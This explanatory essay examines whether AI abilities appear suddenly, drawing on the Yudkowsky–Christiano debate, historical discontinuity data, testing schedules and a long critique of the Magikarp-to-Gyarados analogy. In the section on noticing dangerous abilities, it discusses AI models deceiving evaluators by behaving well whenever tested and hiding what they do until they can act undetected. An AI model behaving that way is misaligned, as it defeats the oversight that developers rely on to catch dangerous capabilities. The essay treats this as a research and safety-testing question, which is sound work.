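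Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the original was not. He also argues that obstacles elsewhere can hide progress. If approving and distributing a vaccine takes most of the time, designing it in an hour instead of a day makes little difference to the economy.

His main evidence is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10 percent of their effect on the environment. By his account, Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for that kind of effect, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

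Yudkowsky agrees that this should change the curve somewhat, and says GPT-3 was already general in a shallow way because it had learned from so much text. But he thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring many new skills at once, since evolution usually changes only a few genes at a time. AI developers might find such a change before shallower systems have had much economic effect.

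This is good evidence that such a change is possible, but one case can't show how likely developers are to find one. The answer also depends on what counts as sudden. Yudkowsky himself notes that people could later design nuclear plants with the same brains that had evolved for tasks such as making stone hand axes. Much of humanity's effect on the world therefore came from knowledge that people accumulated after their brains had evolved. That accumulation was fast compared with evolution but took many lifetimes.

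The two views differ in what people should see beforehand. Christiano expects several years of exceptional economic growth. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend, and thinks the decisive system will probably be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. If world output doubled in four years without a catastrophe, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Ordinary growth today is much weaker evidence about who is right, because Christiano doesn't expect rapid growth until AI becomes much more powerful.

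### How often other technologies have jumped

Past technologies offer a rough base rate for discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, ships, explosives and books. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new level had arrived. If a measure stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

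They counted discontinuities of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point was a real departure from it.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one discontinuity of more than 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with at least one large discontinuity | 15 |
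| Trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity | 12 |
| Separate events that caused large, robust discontinuities | 10 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that some of these ten events fit the threshold argument well. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner, a discontinuity of roughly 350 years. With enough range, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Long-range missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace argues that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted it.

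Other jumps had different causes. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight. Nuclear weapons, which release a different kind of energy, then improved on them about 2,000-fold. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money and nobody built a larger one for about 40 years.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead if sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date.

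Twelve of 38 trends is 32 percent, but AI Impacts warns that this is at best a loose upper limit because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately examined 50 technologies and found a "big" discontinuity in 12, or 24 percent. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post assumes for comparison, the figure would be 8 percent.

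The AI Impacts study is reassuring about any particular AI ability but less so about AI abilities in general, because a jump is more likely somewhere among many trends than in any one of them. On average, a trend in the study had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity each year, which comes to about 1 percent over ten years. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 unrelated trends jumps within ten years is 63 percent.

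Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. For image recognition, researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012.

A ten-year cutoff is also much too high for a field that moves this fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year discontinuity would be 17 extra doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase. The gain that came with the o1 models, equal to about a year of earlier progress on Epoch's index, wouldn't count. Yet having even one year less to prepare safeguards could matter a great deal to a company.

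Grace found that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capabilities may be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened with the o1 models.

### Will there be time to notice a dangerous ability?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, thinks there will be plenty of time to notice harmful abilities in AI. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he argues that AI's abilities, including deception, will develop gradually, as they do in people. He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter recruited her three-year-old brother to mislead him, but whispered her instructions so loudly that he heard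 all of them. Ng expects AI's first attempts at deception to be similarly easy to spot, provided that developers keep monitoring their systems and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave).

Ng cites Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's work on metrics as evidence, but it doesn't explain every jump. He also says that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, surprised the public but followed years of gradual improvement. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from AlphaGo, which he says needed few new ideas but broke the trend in playing strength. Both could be right, because years of gradual improvement can come before a sudden one.

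Even if Ng is right that abilities develop gradually, developers can be surprised if they test too rarely. Suppose the odds that a model succeeds at a dangerous task double every month. Its success rate would rise from 10 to 90 percent, an 81-fold increase in the odds, in 6.3 months. A developer who tests once a year could find almost no sign of the ability in one test and near-perfect performance in the next.

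The table shows how often the developer would have to test if a success rate of 10 percent triggers a response, the response takes two months, and it has to be finished before the rate reaches 90 percent. In the worst case, the model passes 10 percent just after a test.

| Odds of success double every | Time from 10 to 90 percent | Longest gap between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.7 months | 10.7 months |
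| 1 month | 6.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Half a month | 3.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Quarter of a month | 1.6 months | No gap is short enough |

More sensitive tests also give developers earlier warning. If the odds of success double every month, a test that can detect a 1 percent success rate gives about three and a half months' more warning than one that can detect only rates of 10 percent or more. At a 1 percent success rate, a developer needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

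A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If retrying is easy and one success is enough to cause harm, the developer would have to respond while the success rate is still very low, long before it reaches 90 percent.

A fixed schedule can also miss changes between tests. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose sharply between models released only weeks apart, and changing the harness alone also raised them. Developers would therefore need to retest whenever they substantially change a model's training, tools or harness, as well as during and after long training runs. Waiting for signs in the economy, as Christiano's definition might suggest, would not replace these tests, because growth figures can't show whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

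More frequent testing doesn't help with an ability that nobody thought to test. As the aeroplane example suggests, a partial remedy is to measure both success at a dangerous task and the abilities the task depends on. Before 1919, aeroplanes had no effect on Atlantic crossing times, even though their range was increasing.

Deception is harder to test for, because a model capable of it might behave well whenever it is tested. Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it is doing would avoid acting, since it would get caught, while one able to hide everything might act. He agrees with Ng that weaker forms of the ability would come first, but thinks developers could mistake them for good behaviour. If he is right, testing the finished model every week could falsely reassure developers, who would need to look for deception earlier in training, while the model is still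 bad at it.

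## Is Magikarp evolving into Gyarados a good illustration?

Developers are more likely to look for early signs of an ability if they expect to find some. Someone who pictures AI progress as a Magikarp evolving into a Gyarados wouldn't expect any, because Magikarp is hopeless in battle until it evolves.

The comparison is informal and has no known published source, so there is no original argument to assess. TV Tropes' *Magikarp Power*, a page on a fan-written wiki about storytelling, applies the phrase "Magikarp Power" to anything that seems useless at first but becomes highly effective with patience. This definition covers gradual improvement as well as sudden jumps. The page's examples include the chess pawn, which can become a queen in a single move, and the wizards of Dungeons & Dragons, who start out weaker than fighters and overtake them as they learn more spells. The analogy is unrelated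 to the "SolidGoldMagikarp" token, a string of text that made some language models behave erratically, as Braun recounts in *SolidGoldMagikarp*.

### What happens at level 20

A Pokémon earns experience points in battle and gains a level each time its total reaches a set amount. According to the *Magikarp* page on Bulbapedia, a fan-written encyclopedia, Magikarp is one of the species that gain levels slowly. Until level 15 its only move is Splash, which does nothing. It then learns Tackle, a basic attack, but is too weak to do much damage with it. From level 20 it can evolve into Gyarados.

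Every species has six base statistics. Magikarp's add up to 200, and Gyarados's add up to 540, according to *Gyarados*, a data page for a fan-made version of the games. Ignoring the hidden bonuses that make some individuals stronger than others, a Pokémon's actual value for most statistics is

statistic = 2 × base × level / 100 + 5

rounded down. For HP, the amount of damage a Pokémon can take, the last term is the level plus 10 instead of 5. These formulas reproduce the lowest values that Bulbapedia lists for Magikarp at levels 50 and 100, after a 10 percent penalty on everything except HP for an unfavourable temperament.

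The table includes a Magikarp that has reached level 20 without evolving, which is possible because players can cancel the change.

| Statistic | Magikarp, level 19 | Magikarp, level 20 | Gyarados, level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 36 | 38 | 68 |
| Attack | 8 | 9 | 55 |
| Defence | 25 | 27 | 36 |
| Special Attack | 10 | 11 | 29 |
| Special Defence | 12 | 13 | 45 |
| Speed | 35 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 126 | 135 | 270 |

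Evolution at level 20 doubles Magikarp's stat total, but very unevenly. Attack becomes about six times as high, while Speed doesn't change. A level-20 Gyarados has two more points of Speed than a level-19 Magikarp because of the extra level.

The rise in Attack couldn't be predicted from Magikarp's earlier levels. Between levels 1 and 19, its Attack goes from 5 to 8, gaining a point every five levels. Evolving at level 20 raises it to 55. At the earlier rate, it would reach 55 at level 250, but the maximum level is 100. By the method AI Impacts uses for discontinuities, with levels in place of years, this is 230 levels of earlier progress in one step.

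The change is also discontinuous. A Magikarp that is one experience point short of level 20 has an Attack of 8, and with one more point it becomes a Gyarados with an Attack of 55. Experience comes in whole points, so finer sampling would not reveal an Attack value in between.

A Magikarp evolves only when it gains a level and is then at level 20 or above, so it can be at a high level without having evolved. In 2013 a Pokémon Center in Nagoya gave away a level-99 Magikarp. By the formula, its Attack without bonuses would be 24, less than half that of a level-20 Gyarados.

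### What the comparison gets right

The player puts in steady effort, sees poor results for a long time, and then gets a large improvement that the earlier results didn't suggest. The GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition looked much like this. A researcher who had seen only the small models' scores might reasonably have given up.

The game also shows why the choice of measure matters. Someone who tracked only Speed would miss the transformation, just as someone who tested the GPT-3 models only on trivia would have seen steady improvement. Battles don't reveal every ability either. According to Bulbapedia, a long-lived Magikarp can use Splash, the move that does nothing in a fight, to leap high enough to scale mountains.

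### Where the comparison breaks down

Levels are stages in the life of one fish, so they correspond to steps in a single training run. Different model sizes would correspond to different fish, each at the end of its training. The comparison therefore fits grokking better than it fits the GPT-3 results, and it gives no basis for predicting whether a larger model will have an ability that a smaller one lacks.

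Pokémon's designers set Magikarp's evolution at level 20, but nobody writes a rule that a language model will learn to add at 13 billion parameters. Wei considers emergent abilities notable partly because developers train the model only to predict the next word and don't specify its abilities. The closest thing to a designed threshold in AI research is the pass mark on a test, which people do choose. But a pass mark is part of the scoring, whereas Magikarp's Attack rises by 46 points when it evolves, however anyone scores its battles. The analogy therefore assumes, without evidence, that jumps in AI capabilities are real rather than products of the metric. It also implies a break in the curve, which is a stronger claim than the one Wei defends.

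Every Magikarp can evolve at the same level, but AI training runs that differ only in their random seed can learn the same skill at different times or not at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that some seeds produced smooth trends across model sizes and others produced sudden ones, on tests of grammar, addition and multiple-choice questions. The training text also matters. Wei and colleagues say they are not claiming that an ability requires a specific scale, which is a more careful position than their critics sometimes suggest.

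Experienced players know in advance that Magikarp evolves at level 20. A developer is more like a first-time player, who might extend the trend and predict an Attack of 9 at that level. Developers have some tools that this player lacks, such as counting very rare successes or fine-tuning small models, but those tools work only if the weaker model already has some of the ability. Similar tests on a level-19 Magikarp would reveal nothing about Gyarados's strength, because the game doesn't use Gyarados's base statistics until Magikarp evolves.

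In some networks, by contrast, researchers have found a partly built solution before the test score changed, as Nanda and colleagues did with their progress measures. Magikarp's experience points are closer to a count of training steps than to a progress measure. They rise the same way whether or not Magikarp is about to evolve, and they help predict evolution only for someone who already knows the rule for when it evolves.

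Finally, evolution changes five of the six statistics at once, adds a second type, Flying, and can bring a new move. Pocketcraft's *Magikarp*, a guide to a fan-made Pokémon add-on for Minecraft, lists that move as Bite. Language models, by contrast, have mostly gained abilities separately. Two-digit addition improved at smaller model sizes than three-digit addition, and BIG-bench scores rose smoothly on some tasks and jumped on others. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, came closest to a change in everything at once, but they used a new training method, so they are not a good example of steady input producing a transformation.

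### Why a vivid example is not evidence

Evidence should change a forecast only if it is more likely to turn up when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Pokémon's designers wrote the Magikarp rule in the 1990s, and it would be the same whether or not AI abilities jump. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some ability will jump in the next model should therefore keep the forecast at 20 percent after hearing the analogy.

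A measurement inside the network could change the forecast. Suppose some internal signal appears before 60 percent of jumps and in 15 percent of cases where no jump follows. Seeing the signal would multiply the odds of a jump by 4, raising the forecast from 20 percent to 50 percent.

The Magikarp analogy can still shift a forecast. People tend to judge an event more probable when an example comes to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Magikarp is memorable because of what it turns into, while Pokémon that start weak and stay weak are easy to forget. In Wei and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of the BIG-bench tasks that began with scores near chance stayed there for every model tested at the time. A forecaster who expected every flat curve to jump would often have been wrong about those models.

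The analogy can also make people complacent. If they expect nothing before the transformation, they may dismiss a small rise as noise or skip a more sensitive test. For example, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model still failed most three-digit sums, but its score was already nine times that of the next smaller model. People who imagine a fixed threshold may also assume that every model below it is safe.

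*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says that the analogies between grokking and emergent phenomena in other fields can't be ignored, and counts them as further evidence that grokking is a phase transition (an abrupt change of state, such as freezing) from memorisation to understanding. Such an analogy can be some evidence if there is reason to think that the two systems follow similar mathematics, but that reason has to come from studying the network. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied built its circuit gradually, so a sudden switch from memorising to understanding is at best an incomplete description.

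### Freezing water and whipped cream

In a 2024 introduction to AI safety, Nicky Case, who makes online explainers and games, discusses whether developers can get much further by scaling up existing methods. Case suggests that an AI could make huge gains past some tipping point, just as water suddenly becomes ice at 0°C, and cites grokking as some evidence. Grokking is weak support for a claim about scale, though, because it happens as one small network keeps training.

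Water is still a better comparison than Magikarp. Nobody designed its freezing point, and dissolved salt lowers it, much as different training text can change when a model learns something. Chance also affects when water freezes, since very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a crystal forms.

How sudden the freezing looks depends on what it is plotted against. Cooling a kilogram of water from 20°C to 0°C means removing about 84 kilojoules of heat, and freezing it means removing another 334. If a freezer removes heat at a constant rate, the freezing takes about four times as long as the cooling, and the ice builds up throughout. The frozen share jumps from 0 to 100 percent at 0°C when plotted against temperature, but rises in a straight line once freezing starts when plotted against heat removed. The loss threshold that the Zhipu team reported could also look more or less sudden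 on a different axis.

The water analogy is weakest on prediction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares the unpredictable emergence of AI abilities to water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature, but anyone who has seen water freeze can predict when it will happen again. The comparison works only for someone who has never seen ice, and that person couldn't know there was a threshold to look for.

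*Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* uses "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from an increase in quantity, and keeps "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Uranium is a sharp case because a chain reaction can sustain itself only when enough material is packed closely together. Specialisation is more gradual, since a town can support more kinds of work as it grows. Magikarp's evolution is sharp, like the uranium example, but an ability can be emergent in the broader sense without any threshold.

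Sloan, in *phase change*, says language models' new abilities are as sudden and surprising as frozen water or whipped cream. Whipped cream is the more useful comparison. A cook whisks for some time with little visible change, and then the cream stiffens fairly quickly. Meanwhile, air bubbles have been collecting and droplets of fat have been joining up around them, so someone who knew where to look could have found progress before the cream stiffened. The time it takes depends on the temperature and the fat content, and milk never stiffens however long the cook whisks it. The comparison has no equivalent of the scoring problem, which Barak's hurdle illustrates better.

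### A more faithful Magikarp

The game would be closer to what researchers have found if Magikarp didn't evolve at a fixed level, but instead had a 20 percent chance of evolving each time it gained a level from 16 onwards. By level 20, about 67 percent would have evolved, and the average Attack would be about 40, although each fish would have either 9 or 55. A player with one fish would see a sudden change at a level that depended on luck, while someone who averaged the Attack of a thousand fish would see a steep but fairly smooth rise.

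The traits would also change separately. A fish might gain a Gyarados's Attack several levels before its Special Defence, and its total strength would grow more evenly than any one statistic. A Magikarp's diet would affect its chances of evolving, and some would never evolve. In some Magikarp, the new muscles would be visible on careful examination before they made any difference in battle. Some apparent transformations would be ordinary growth in fish that had just become strong enough to win.
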